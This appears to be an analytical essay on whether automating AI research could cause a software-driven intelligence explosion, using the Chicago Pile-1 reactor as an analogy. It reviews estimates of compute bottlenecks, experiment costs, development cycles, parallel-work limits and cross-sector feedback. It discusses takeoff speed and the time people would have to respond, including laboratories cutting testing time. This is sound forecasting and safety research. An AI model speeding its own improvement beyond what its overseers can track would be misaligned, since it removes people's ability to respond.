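A feedback loop could speed up AI research inside laboratories without transforming the rest of the economy if AI surpassed people at optimising programs but lacked the data to learn other practical work. Cunningham and colleagues think the faster progress might extend to other tasks with answers that are easy to check, including much of coding and mathematics. Slow economic growth therefore does little to rule out such a loop, and rapid progress on coding tests is weak evidence that AI will soon transform the wider economy.

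Bottlenecks can also arise within algorithms. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Progress may accelerate while the improvable process still uses much of the computing power, then stall once the other process uses nearly all of it.

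Cunningham and colleagues predict growth spurts, partly because they expect AI to help with some research tasks more than others. They expect it to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. If AI later became able to improve model design, another spurt could follow.

### Learning the missing tasks

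A bottleneck argument is weak if it assumes that people will always have to do the tasks they do today. Jones and Tonetti provide some of the best evidence against that assumption. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at their historical rate on the tasks they already did. With a lower σ of 0.1, the loss is still 57 per cent. Most growth therefore came from automating the weak links that had held it back.

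The human task people mention most often is research taste, or judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust. Favaro and Clark suggest that AI may fail at this for a time and then become good at it, as happened with explaining jokes. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the scores do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, although it also relies on an AI judge.

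Laboratories can also reorganise research so that it needs less judgement. In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours. Because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, the agents could replace some insight with many attempts. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the score did not measure everything important.

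Favaro and Clark argue that even if AI lacked good research taste, it would bring "compounding acceleration", because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions. Amdahl's law supports a large gain but not a compounding one. If setting directions was 5 per cent of the original work, research could become at most 20 times as fast, and would then stop accelerating unless the human share kept shrinking. That speedup would still be extraordinary, and a laboratory might reach it without ever automating judgement. Replacing judgement with large numbers of trials also takes a lot of computing power, which could then limit the pace of research.

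## Compute and experiments as bottlenecks

Even if AI could do every research task, a laboratory would still need computers to test its ideas. The feedback gain, G, is calculated with outside inputs held fixed, and chips are the most important of these inputs. A takeoff driven by software alone is possible only if better algorithms can keep speeding up research on the same machines.

### Three uses for the same chips

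AI laboratories use compute to train the models they release, to run experiments, and to run finished models (inference). Experiments are mostly training runs that test whether an idea works. Inference now includes running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started below 1 per cent. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory can run more AI researchers only by taking chips from experiments or training, unless it finds more efficient algorithms.

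Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments on models of a given capability, but not more experiments at the size of a laboratory's largest model. If a laboratory spends as much compute on experiments as on its largest training run, it can run one full-sized experiment, or a hundred at 1 per cent of full size, however good its algorithms are.

Experiments could therefore hold back the feedback loop. A thousand times as many AI researchers might propose a thousand times as many ideas, but most would go untested. How much this matters depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers' work. As with AI and human work, a σ below 1 would cap the pace of research.

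### Two readings of the same spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first worked out what each value would imply once AI can replace human researchers and the number of chips is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when the return to research, r, exceeds 1.
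- If σ is 1, the gain is r multiplied by labour's share of the research effort, so r must be higher.
- If σ is below 1, the contribution of extra AI researchers fades towards zero. Acceleration can then last only if past discoveries speed up research by themselves. A human team of constant size could produce an explosion under that condition, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu assume that laboratories buy the cheapest mix of compute and labour for the research they want to do. If so, σ can be estimated from how compute per employee changes as wages change relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu did this with 27 yearly observations, using staff counts, estimated wages and the rental price of chips. When they counted research compute directly, their estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a laboratory uses six times as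 much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute.

Counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

A made-up example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rises sixfold, and the largest training run grows tenfold. Compute looks like a good substitute for labour, because the laboratory bought much more of it when it became cheaper relative to wages. But a full-sized experiment now costs five times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory runs only 40 per cent fewer of them per employee. Measured by this small drop in experiments, σ appears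 to be only about 0.3.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments the same every year, so the data cannot be used to tell how laboratories changed it. If the direct count of compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. The paper's lasting contribution is identifying the most important question, whether experiments must grow along with the largest models.

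Even the middle case, where σ is 1, makes acceleration much harder. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort at OpenAI. Their figures for the growth of OpenAI's computing power, staff and algorithms since late 2022 imply an r of about 0.96. With chips fixed, only the remaining third of the effort grows as AI improves, so G is about 0.32 and acceleration would require an r above 3.

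### Gains that depend on scale

A shortage of training compute could also weaken the loop, because some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only in large models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where that gain came from.

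Researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed without each one. Most made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from an older type of network, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Published estimates for improvements they did not test added less than another factor of ten. The total gain for small models was therefore less than 100-fold, far short of the estimated 22,000-fold.

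Much of the missing gain appeared when they trained networks of different sizes. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate the ratio was about 77 at the scale of 2017 models.

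Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times at the scale of 2023. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The numbers are uncertain because the largest network in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters (adjustable values), and the researchers had to extrapolate to models that used vastly more compute.

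Historical rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to progress with a fixed supply of chips. A laboratory that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and discovered nothing afterwards would still have seen its advantage over the LSTM grow as it trained larger models. Anyone measuring that advantage would have recorded years of algorithmic progress, but the laboratory would have made none if its training compute had stayed fixed.

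### When algorithms and compute are not interchangeable

Forecasters usually treat capability as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, or A × T, so doubling either one has the same effect. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Here, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. The units in the table are arbitrary.

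| Algorithmic efficiency, A | Training compute, T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two formulas give the same results in the first two rows, so data on progress up to that point could not be used to distinguish them. In the third row, algorithms improve tenfold again, but capability stays the same under the alternative formula. AI stops getting better at research, so G falls to zero. When training compute then rises tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold, because the laboratory can now use the algorithms it had already found. A chip shortage could therefore delay a jump in capability and make it larger when new chips arrive.

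Real algorithms probably lie between these formulas. Models that leave out the difference can show how automation affects research but not whether a shortage of chips would stop it. Tadepalli, for example, leaves bottlenecks in training and experimental compute to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues also answer their own example. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their runs kept growing, which gave them little reason to look for other kinds. If chips were fixed, people or AI systems might search for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as some university researchers already do. This shift, which economists call "directed technical change", could keep the loop going, but past progress gives little information about how many such algorithms exist.

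### Smaller, cheaper and better experiments

Tom Davidson gave the fullest answer to the experiment bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues, among other points, that research needs compute only to run experiments, and that better algorithms let each experiment use less of it. If a doubling of A allows twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments, both inputs grow at the same rate, and G again equals r for any value of σ.

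This argument fails if only experiments near the size of the largest models are useful. Davidson replies that the world can now run far fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. He argues that if these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken this reply, because much of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs, which could have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

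*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides better evidence that small experiments can be enough. It catalogues 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. The original Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight older chips, so the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from small experiments, even though it mostly benefited large models.

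Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, not failed attempts or later work that showed an idea still helped at larger scale. Josephson (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Finding an idea may take much less compute than learning which of a hundred promising ideas will still work in a model a thousand times larger, in which case the bottleneck is mainly in validation.

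Davidson also argues that better researchers get more from the same compute by choosing more informative experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Economists take many of their estimates of σ from studies of factories, which measure the effect of more workers but not of more intelligent ones.

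Those studies imply low ceilings. One estimates σ at about 0.7 for American manufacturing. If that value held for AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute, research on fixed chips could speed up at most about sixfold. Forethought considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible and places σ between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of at least 32-fold. It bases this range on conversations with AI researchers and on reasoning about what they could do with unlimited help, not on measurement. Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute, A × T, at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

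### Experiments on the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of existing data will settle little, and propose three kinds of experiment. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A third would measure how much past progress came from better training data instead of better algorithms. They acknowledge that very few organisations have enough compute to run a test at full scale.

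Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both the labour and the compute that teams receive, perhaps using AI workers to save money. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling one input reveals very little about σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 41 per cent if σ is 1, and few managers could tell the difference. With 100 times the researchers, output would roughly double if σ is 0.5 and rise tenfold if σ is 1. To be useful, an experiment therefore needs to vary the ratio of labour to compute widely.

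The closest test so far, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), holds compute fixed and varies who designs the experiments. AI models and human experts worked on eight research problems, with up to 40 hours on a single H100 for each attempt. They proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder wrote everyone's code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37), so replacing the expert with the model on these problems was like having more than twice as much chip time.

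This supports Davidson's claim that better researchers can make up for a lack of compute, but leading models are improving much faster at saving compute than at getting better final results. Their compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, meaning they need fewer experiments to reach a given result. Their final scores relative to the experts, at the full budget, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

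Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thought can replace experiments. They made one model think much longer between experiments, which raised its compute efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53 per cent. The range for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. In another test, models predicted the scores of experiments before seeing them. The accuracy of the best predictions was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the maximum that random variation allows. A researcher who could predict results that well could skip many of the experiments.

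The benchmark's problems are small and come with fast, reliable scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the models' compute efficiency fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a newly invented component. The study therefore shows that AI can save compute on well-defined problems, but not that its discoveries would work in the largest models.

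Other results suggest that AI can run short of ideas before it runs short of compute. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, even though that spending covered both thinking and experiments. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same AI coding agents and found that runs using more of their compute budget tended to score higher (correlation 0.55). The agents decided how much to use, so successful runs may simply have continued for longer. Ho and Whitfill proposed assigning different compute budgets at random, but none of these studies did so.

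### How far fixed chips let the loop run

A fixed input can prevent acceleration or stop it only after a very large gain. Suppose σ is below 1, labour and compute have equal weights, and the compute needed per experiment does not fall. AI's research work grows in proportion to A. The table shows the factor by which A can grow before G falls to 1.

| σ between labour and compute | r = 1.5 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
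|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No acceleration | 2 | 3 |
| 0.83 | No acceleration | 32 | 243 |
| 0.91 | No acceleration | 1,024 | About 59,000 |

All nine cases have a hard ceiling on the pace of research. With an r of 1.5, the gain is below 1 from the start, so the ceiling hardly matters. With an r of 4, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.91 increases the improvement during acceleration from threefold to about 59,000-fold.

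Current estimates of r are near 1, which would place AI in the first column. But those estimates are uncertain, and if the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as algorithms improve, the table no longer applies and G equals r. The case against a software-driven takeoff is therefore strongest if useful experiments must stay close in size to the largest models, and much weaker if small experiments are a reliable guide to large models.

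A pile also contains a fixed amount of uranium, which limits the total energy it can release, but the reaction can grow enormously before the fuel runs low. Chicago Pile-1 used up a negligible part of its uranium during its first run, so the limit had no effect on k. Chips can restrict AI research much sooner, because every new AI researcher competes for the same machines. Anyone who uses the pile to argue for a fast takeoff, or fixed chips to rule one out, needs to show whether a large gain would come before this competition became strong.

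## Development cycles, delays and limits on parallel work

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips must train, test and deploy a new model before that model can speed up research on the next one. The development cycle is the time between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. The feedback gain determines whether improvements build on one another, while the length of the cycle affects how fast they do so and therefore how long people have to respond. Reactor engineers make the same distinction, because the same k can mean growth over minutes or over a fraction of a second.

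### Prompt and delayed neutrons

The delayed neutrons that made Chicago Pile-1 easy to control make up only 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235, according to *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Energy handbook. Prompt neutrons emerge almost at once, but the fragments that emit delayed neutrons have half-lives between 0.23 and 55.7 seconds.

The few delayed neutrons slow the whole reaction. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, another part of the handbook, gives an example in which a prompt generation lasts 0.00005 seconds and a delayed one 12.5 seconds. The average generation time is 0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.081 seconds, some 1,600 times as long as a prompt generation.

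With its k of 1.0006, Chicago Pile-1 needed about 1,155 generations to double its neutron population. The table shows how long that takes for different generation times.

| Generation time | Time to double at k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 milliseconds (the handbook's prompt value) | 0.06 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | 1.2 seconds |
| 81 milliseconds (average including delayed neutrons) | 94 seconds |

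The last row is close to the 83 seconds implied by Fermi's reported relaxation time. The first two rows show what would have happened at the same k if every neutron had been prompt. Neutrons survive longer in graphite than in water, so a generation time of one millisecond is probably more accurate for the Chicago pile than the handbook's example. Yudkowsky's figure of a tenth of a second implies a generation time of about 0.09 milliseconds, which is probably too short. Nobody could have controlled the pile by hand at any of these prompt-only speeds.

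In the real pile, each delayed neutron started a prompt chain that died out after about 170 neutrons in all and led to about 1.10 new delayed neutrons, which appeared an average of 12.5 seconds later. The neutron population therefore grew by about 10 per cent every 12.5 seconds and doubled in about a minute and a half.

### The 0.65 per cent margin

Once k exceeds about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and the delayed ones no longer limit how fast it grows. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe this margin as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. They argue that Fermi stayed within it because he understood the physics in advance. They also imagine an unknown effect that raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the reaction grew. With a prompt generation of one millisecond, the neutron population would then have doubled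 about every 0.05 seconds, too fast for anyone to drop in the emergency cadmium.

Fermi's colleagues understood the role of delayed neutrons before they built the pile, but they didn't know the margin precisely. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the bomb project, reports a May 1942 measurement that put the delayed share of neutrons at 1.0 per cent, give or take 0.2. Smyth thought that a pile with a k of 1.01 when all its controls were out would be easy to control. By the modern figure for the delayed share, such a pile would go well past the margin with all its controls out. The Chicago team left plenty of room for error by stopping at a k of 1.0006.

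"Explodes" is too strong a word for what happens just beyond the margin. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Frisch, 1945) describes how a team at Los Alamos crossed it on purpose by dropping a slug of enriched uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly. For about a hundredth of a second, prompt neutrons sustained the reaction, and the neutron population grew by a factor of up to a trillion. One burst warmed the material by just over 6 °C. Frisch expected that if the slug had stuck, the blast would have equalled a few ounces of high explosive. The growth was far too fast for people to react, but the damage depended on how far k rose and how long it stayed there.

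The margin applies to AI only if research has both a fast feedback loop and a slow one. Better tools, instructions or code for running existing models can speed up research within days. Other improvements help only after a new training run, or after a chip maker has built another factory. If the slow loop supplies a share b of the total gain, and the gains from the two loops add, the fast loop's gain alone exceeds 1 once the total exceeds 1/(1 − b).

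| Share of the gain from slow routes | Total gain at which fast routes reach 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.65% (delayed neutrons in uranium-235) | 1.0065 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |

The margin is narrow in uranium only because so few neutrons are delayed. Nobody has measured what share of improvements in AI research is similarly delayed. If most large improvements require a newly trained model, the gain could be far above 1 while the pace of training runs still limits growth. That share could also fall, for instance if AI systems learned to improve themselves without retraining, whereas no operator can change the proportion of delayed neutrons in uranium-235. The figure of 0.65 per cent is therefore not evidence that the margin in AI is small, though Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that it is dangerous to approach a threshold whose position is unknown.

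### The delay limit

Burtsev calculates how fast improvements can build on one another when each takes a time τ (tau) to return as faster research. Take again two identical laboratories, one with a small lead. Let R be the reproduction number and h the rate at which the lead would shrink without feedback. If the extra research from the lead arrives one cycle late, the lead grows at a rate m, where:

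m = h × (R × e^(−mτ) − 1)

If m equalled ln(R)/τ, the term R × e^(−mτ) would equal 1 and the right-hand side would be zero. For any R above 1, m must therefore stay below ln(R)/τ, although it gets closer to this limit as research speeds up and h rises. At the limit, the lead is multiplied by R once per cycle. The table shows the lead's shortest possible doubling time.

| Reproduction number, R | Six-month cycle | Five-week cycle |
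|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.6 years | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 3 weeks |

Shortening the cycle from six months to five weeks speeds up amplification about fivefold without changing R. The delayed neutrons in Chicago followed nearly the same rule, with R = 1.10 and τ = 12.5 seconds.

Actual amplification can be much slower than this upper limit. In Burtsev's scenarios, research starts at a pace that gives an h of about 0.083 per year. In the next table, R stays at 1.5 and the starting pace increases.

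| Pace of research | Lead doubles in, with no delay | Lead doubles in, with a six-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 17 years | 18 years |
| 10 times as fast | 20 months | 2.6 years |
| 100 times as fast | 2 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 times as fast | 6 days | 10.5 months |

At the starting pace, the delay hardly matters because research is the slow step. At a thousand times that pace, the delay accounts for almost all of the doubling time, and speeding up research further would barely shorten it. Burtsev assumes the six-month cycle as a plausible interval, so these times are illustrative.

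### Why twice the researchers may not mean faster progress

Another limit may apply before research becomes that fast. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can double its output by repeating what it already does, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because a second copy of an algorithm has no extra value. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results.

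The Jones equation allows for some duplicated work through the exponent λ, but it sets no upper limit on the speed of research. If λ is 0.5, multiplying effort by a hundred always makes research ten times as fast, and multiplying it by a million makes research a thousand times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible for very large increases in effort. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

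*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) shows how much forecasts can depend on this assumption. It uses a λ of 0.75 and assumes that the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade, or almost ten-million-fold in total. Technology then improves about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. At a given level of technology, a ten-million-fold increase in researchers makes research about 175,000 times as fast. If laboratories could use only a 10,000-fold increase, research would be 1,000 times as fast. The paper acknowledges the problem, suggesting that a growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first and leave the harder ones to divide until later.

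Trammell names two bottlenecks in AI research:

- **Serial depth.** Some computations in a training run or experiment can't begin until earlier ones finish. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening any one of them takes better technology, such as faster chips.
- **Coordination.** A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

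These bottlenecks limit how many researchers a laboratory can use productively at any moment. Better "parallelization technology" raises that limit. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. AI could raise the limit sharply once, because new copies of an AI start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly the limit keeps rising.

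In Trammell's first case, the limit on parallel work rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, and the standard models hold. In the second, the limit rises more slowly than the supply but fast enough for an explosion, which takes longer. In the third, the limit rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, so automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

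The feedback gain, G, expresses this numerically. When the ceiling is the limit, G is calculated from the growth in researchers that a laboratory can use instead of the growth in researchers it could run. The table uses a return to research, r, of 1.25.

| Rise in usable researchers for each 1% gain in algorithms | G | Progress with outside inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25 | Accelerates |
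| 0.9% | 1.125 | Accelerates more slowly |
| 0.8% | 1 | Grows at a constant rate |
| 0.5% | 0.625 | Slows |

Current estimates of r are near 1, so even a small lag in the ceiling could bring G below 1. If r is 1.05, this happens once the rise in usable researchers drops below about 0.95 per cent.

This ceiling limits the gains from adding researchers, but AI can also make each researcher better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Trammell agrees that better researchers could help and adds that developers may eventually make AI researchers more varied. Copies of a current model share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Better researchers might also need fewer rounds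 of experiments, which would reduce serial depth.

Nobody yet knows how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much the ceiling moves. But a larger group gets further and so meets harder problems, which could look like a failure to work in parallel. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same score would avoid this. If a hundred agents needed a fifth of the time that one agent needs, harder problems could not explain why the speed-up was fivefold rather than a hundredfold.

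### How fast and how large

Davidson and Houlden estimated that if AI fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into less than one year at about 20 per cent.

Their estimates depend on three main assumptions: the initial speed-up from automation, the return to research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The last is especially speculative and comes from asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a reply to a reader, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

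Development cycles have the opposite effect. The following table uses the earlier example, in which automation cuts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from a year to a month and a half, but with r at 1.2, λ at 1 and no limit on parallel work. It compares the simplest version of Davidson and Houlden's model, in which better algorithms immediately add to research effort, with a laboratory whose AI workforce improves only at the end of each cycle.

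| Development cycle | Time for algorithms to become 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|
| No delay | 9 months |
| Five weeks | 13 months |
| Six months | 24 months |

With no delay, the thousandfold gain arrives before a laboratory on a six-month cycle has replaced its AI researchers twice. Leaving out the cycle makes this explosion look about two and a half times as fast as it would be. Even with the delay, two years is very quick for ten doublings, which would have taken ten years at the old pace. The delay would make the difference for a government that needed a year to respond, but it would help little if the government needed five.

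### Can the cycle get shorter?

The length of the cycle may change as AI improves. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, acknowledge that training a system from scratch takes months but find possible workarounds. One is to spend part of each algorithmic gain on shorter training runs. Suppose the first run takes four months and algorithms become four times as efficient between runs. A laboratory could make each run half as long as the one before and still double its effective training compute each time. Ten runs would then take about eight months instead of forty. Capability would improve less, however, because effective training compute would rise about a thousandfold over ten such rounds, compared with about a millionfold if runs stayed the same length.

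Steps that do not get shorter eventually limit the speed of development. If testing and release take two weeks in every round, the ten rounds last almost 13 months, and testing and release take up nearly all of the tenth. AI might speed up this work too, but some tests require watching how a system behaves over days or weeks, and running more copies at once does not shorten them.

Laboratories can also improve their AI workforce between training runs. A more efficient way of running an existing model adds researchers as soon as engineers install it, so the no-delay row is partly right for that kind of progress. It therefore matters which kind of progress a given r measures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that existing estimates use training efficiency, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the efficiency of running finished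 models. Both the returns and the delays could differ between the two.

AI developers can also choose to shorten some of the delay in their development cycle. A laboratory that fears losing its lead can cut its testing from two months to two weeks, which leaves everyone else less time to respond. The operators of a nuclear pile cannot shorten its delay in this way, because that delay comes from the decay of nuclei.

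## Laboratories, chip makers and the economy as one system

Unlike a nuclear pile, AI research has no physical boundary, so an analyst could calculate the feedback gain for one AI system, the company that built it, the AI industry or the world economy. The gain could be above 1 for some of these and below 1 for others.

### Leakage and the boundary

About 5 per cent of the neutrons in Chicago Pile-1 escaped through its surface, according to Fermi's figures. The reaction lost them only because nothing outside could use them. If a second pile had stood beside the first, some of them would have split uranium in it, and a few of the resulting neutrons would have returned to the first.

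AI laboratories leak ideas when they publish papers, when their staff move to competitors, and when competitors study their products. Unlike a neutron that escapes from a pile, a leaked idea is still available to the laboratory it came from. Leaks can therefore raise the whole field's gain without directly lowering the laboratory's own. They may lower it indirectly if copying reduces the income that pays for the laboratory's chips.

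| Boundary | Inputs from outside | Gains that leave |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | Researchers, chips, data | Ideas that help only other systems |
| One laboratory | Chips, investors' money, published research | Papers, departing staff, products that others copy |
| AI developers and chip makers | Electricity, raw materials, investment | Better medicines, cheaper farming |
| World economy | Sunlight, minerals, land | Almost none |

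Self-sustaining acceleration means acceleration with outside inputs fixed, so its meaning depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Chips are an outside input for a laboratory but part of the loop for an industry that includes chip makers. Widening the boundary keeps every loop in the smaller system, so the gain rises or stays the same, provided that the added parts don't hold back the others. It is therefore more plausible that the economy could pass the threshold than that a single laboratory could. The wider loops are also slower, which matters just as much to anyone worried about a sudden takeoff.

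### Two parts below 1

Suppose that each neutron in pile A leads on average to 0.7 neutrons in A and 0.4 in a neighbouring pile, B, and that the same holds with A and B swapped. Neither pile could sustain a reaction alone. The table starts with 100 neutrons in A and none in B.

| Generation | A without B | A beside B | B | Both piles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
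| 2 | 49 | 65 | 56 | 121 |
| 3 | 34 | 68 | 65 | 133 |
| 5 | 17 | 81 | 80 | 161 |
| 10 | 3 | 130 | 130 | 259 |

Each neutron leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 others, so the combined population grows by 10 per cent in every generation. The four gains form a matrix, a square table of numbers, whose dominant eigenvalue is 1.1. The dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which the system multiplies once its parts have settled into a steady proportion, which here means that the piles have become equal.

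The pair can pass the threshold only if neutrons flow in both directions. Each pile falls 0.3 short of 1, so the product of the two cross gains must exceed 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Cross gains of 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.16, which is enough. Cross gains of 0.8 and 0.1 move more neutrons between the piles in total, but their product is only 0.08 and the eigenvalue is 0.98. If B sends nothing back, the eigenvalue is 0.7, the same as for one pile alone.

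The same arithmetic works for research sectors if elasticities replace neutron counts. In the matrix Cunningham and colleagues describe, each entry is the percentage by which one input's rate of improvement rises when the level of that input or another rises by 1 per cent. If software and chip technology again have own gains of 0.7 and cross gains of 0.4, doubling the quality of software alone raises its rate of improvement by 62 per cent. Because that rate has less than doubled, software's percentage growth rate falls by 19 per cent. If chips double in quality as well, both rates of improvement rise 2.14-fold and both growth rates rise by 7 per cent.

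If the first doubling of software takes a year, ten doublings take about 30 years with no improvement in chips, but only 7.5 years if chips keep pace. Someone who studied each sector separately would find diminishing returns in both and might wrongly conclude that the two together could not accelerate.

### Thirteen per cent of tasks

Davidson and colleagues built an economic model around this condition. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better algorithms, for example, help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI workers. Higher output also pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when the dominant eigenvalue of the whole feedback matrix exceeds 1. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, they explain that for growth to become explosive, each dollar the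 economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

Whether it does depends on three things: the share of income that workers receive, how quickly research gets harder in each technology, and how many tasks AI has taken over in each sector. Davidson and colleagues took the second from published estimates, including those of Bloom and colleagues, and found that:

- growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 per cent of workers' tasks, if it takes over the same share in every sector;
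- growth doubles at 8 per cent, well before that threshold;
- automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods;
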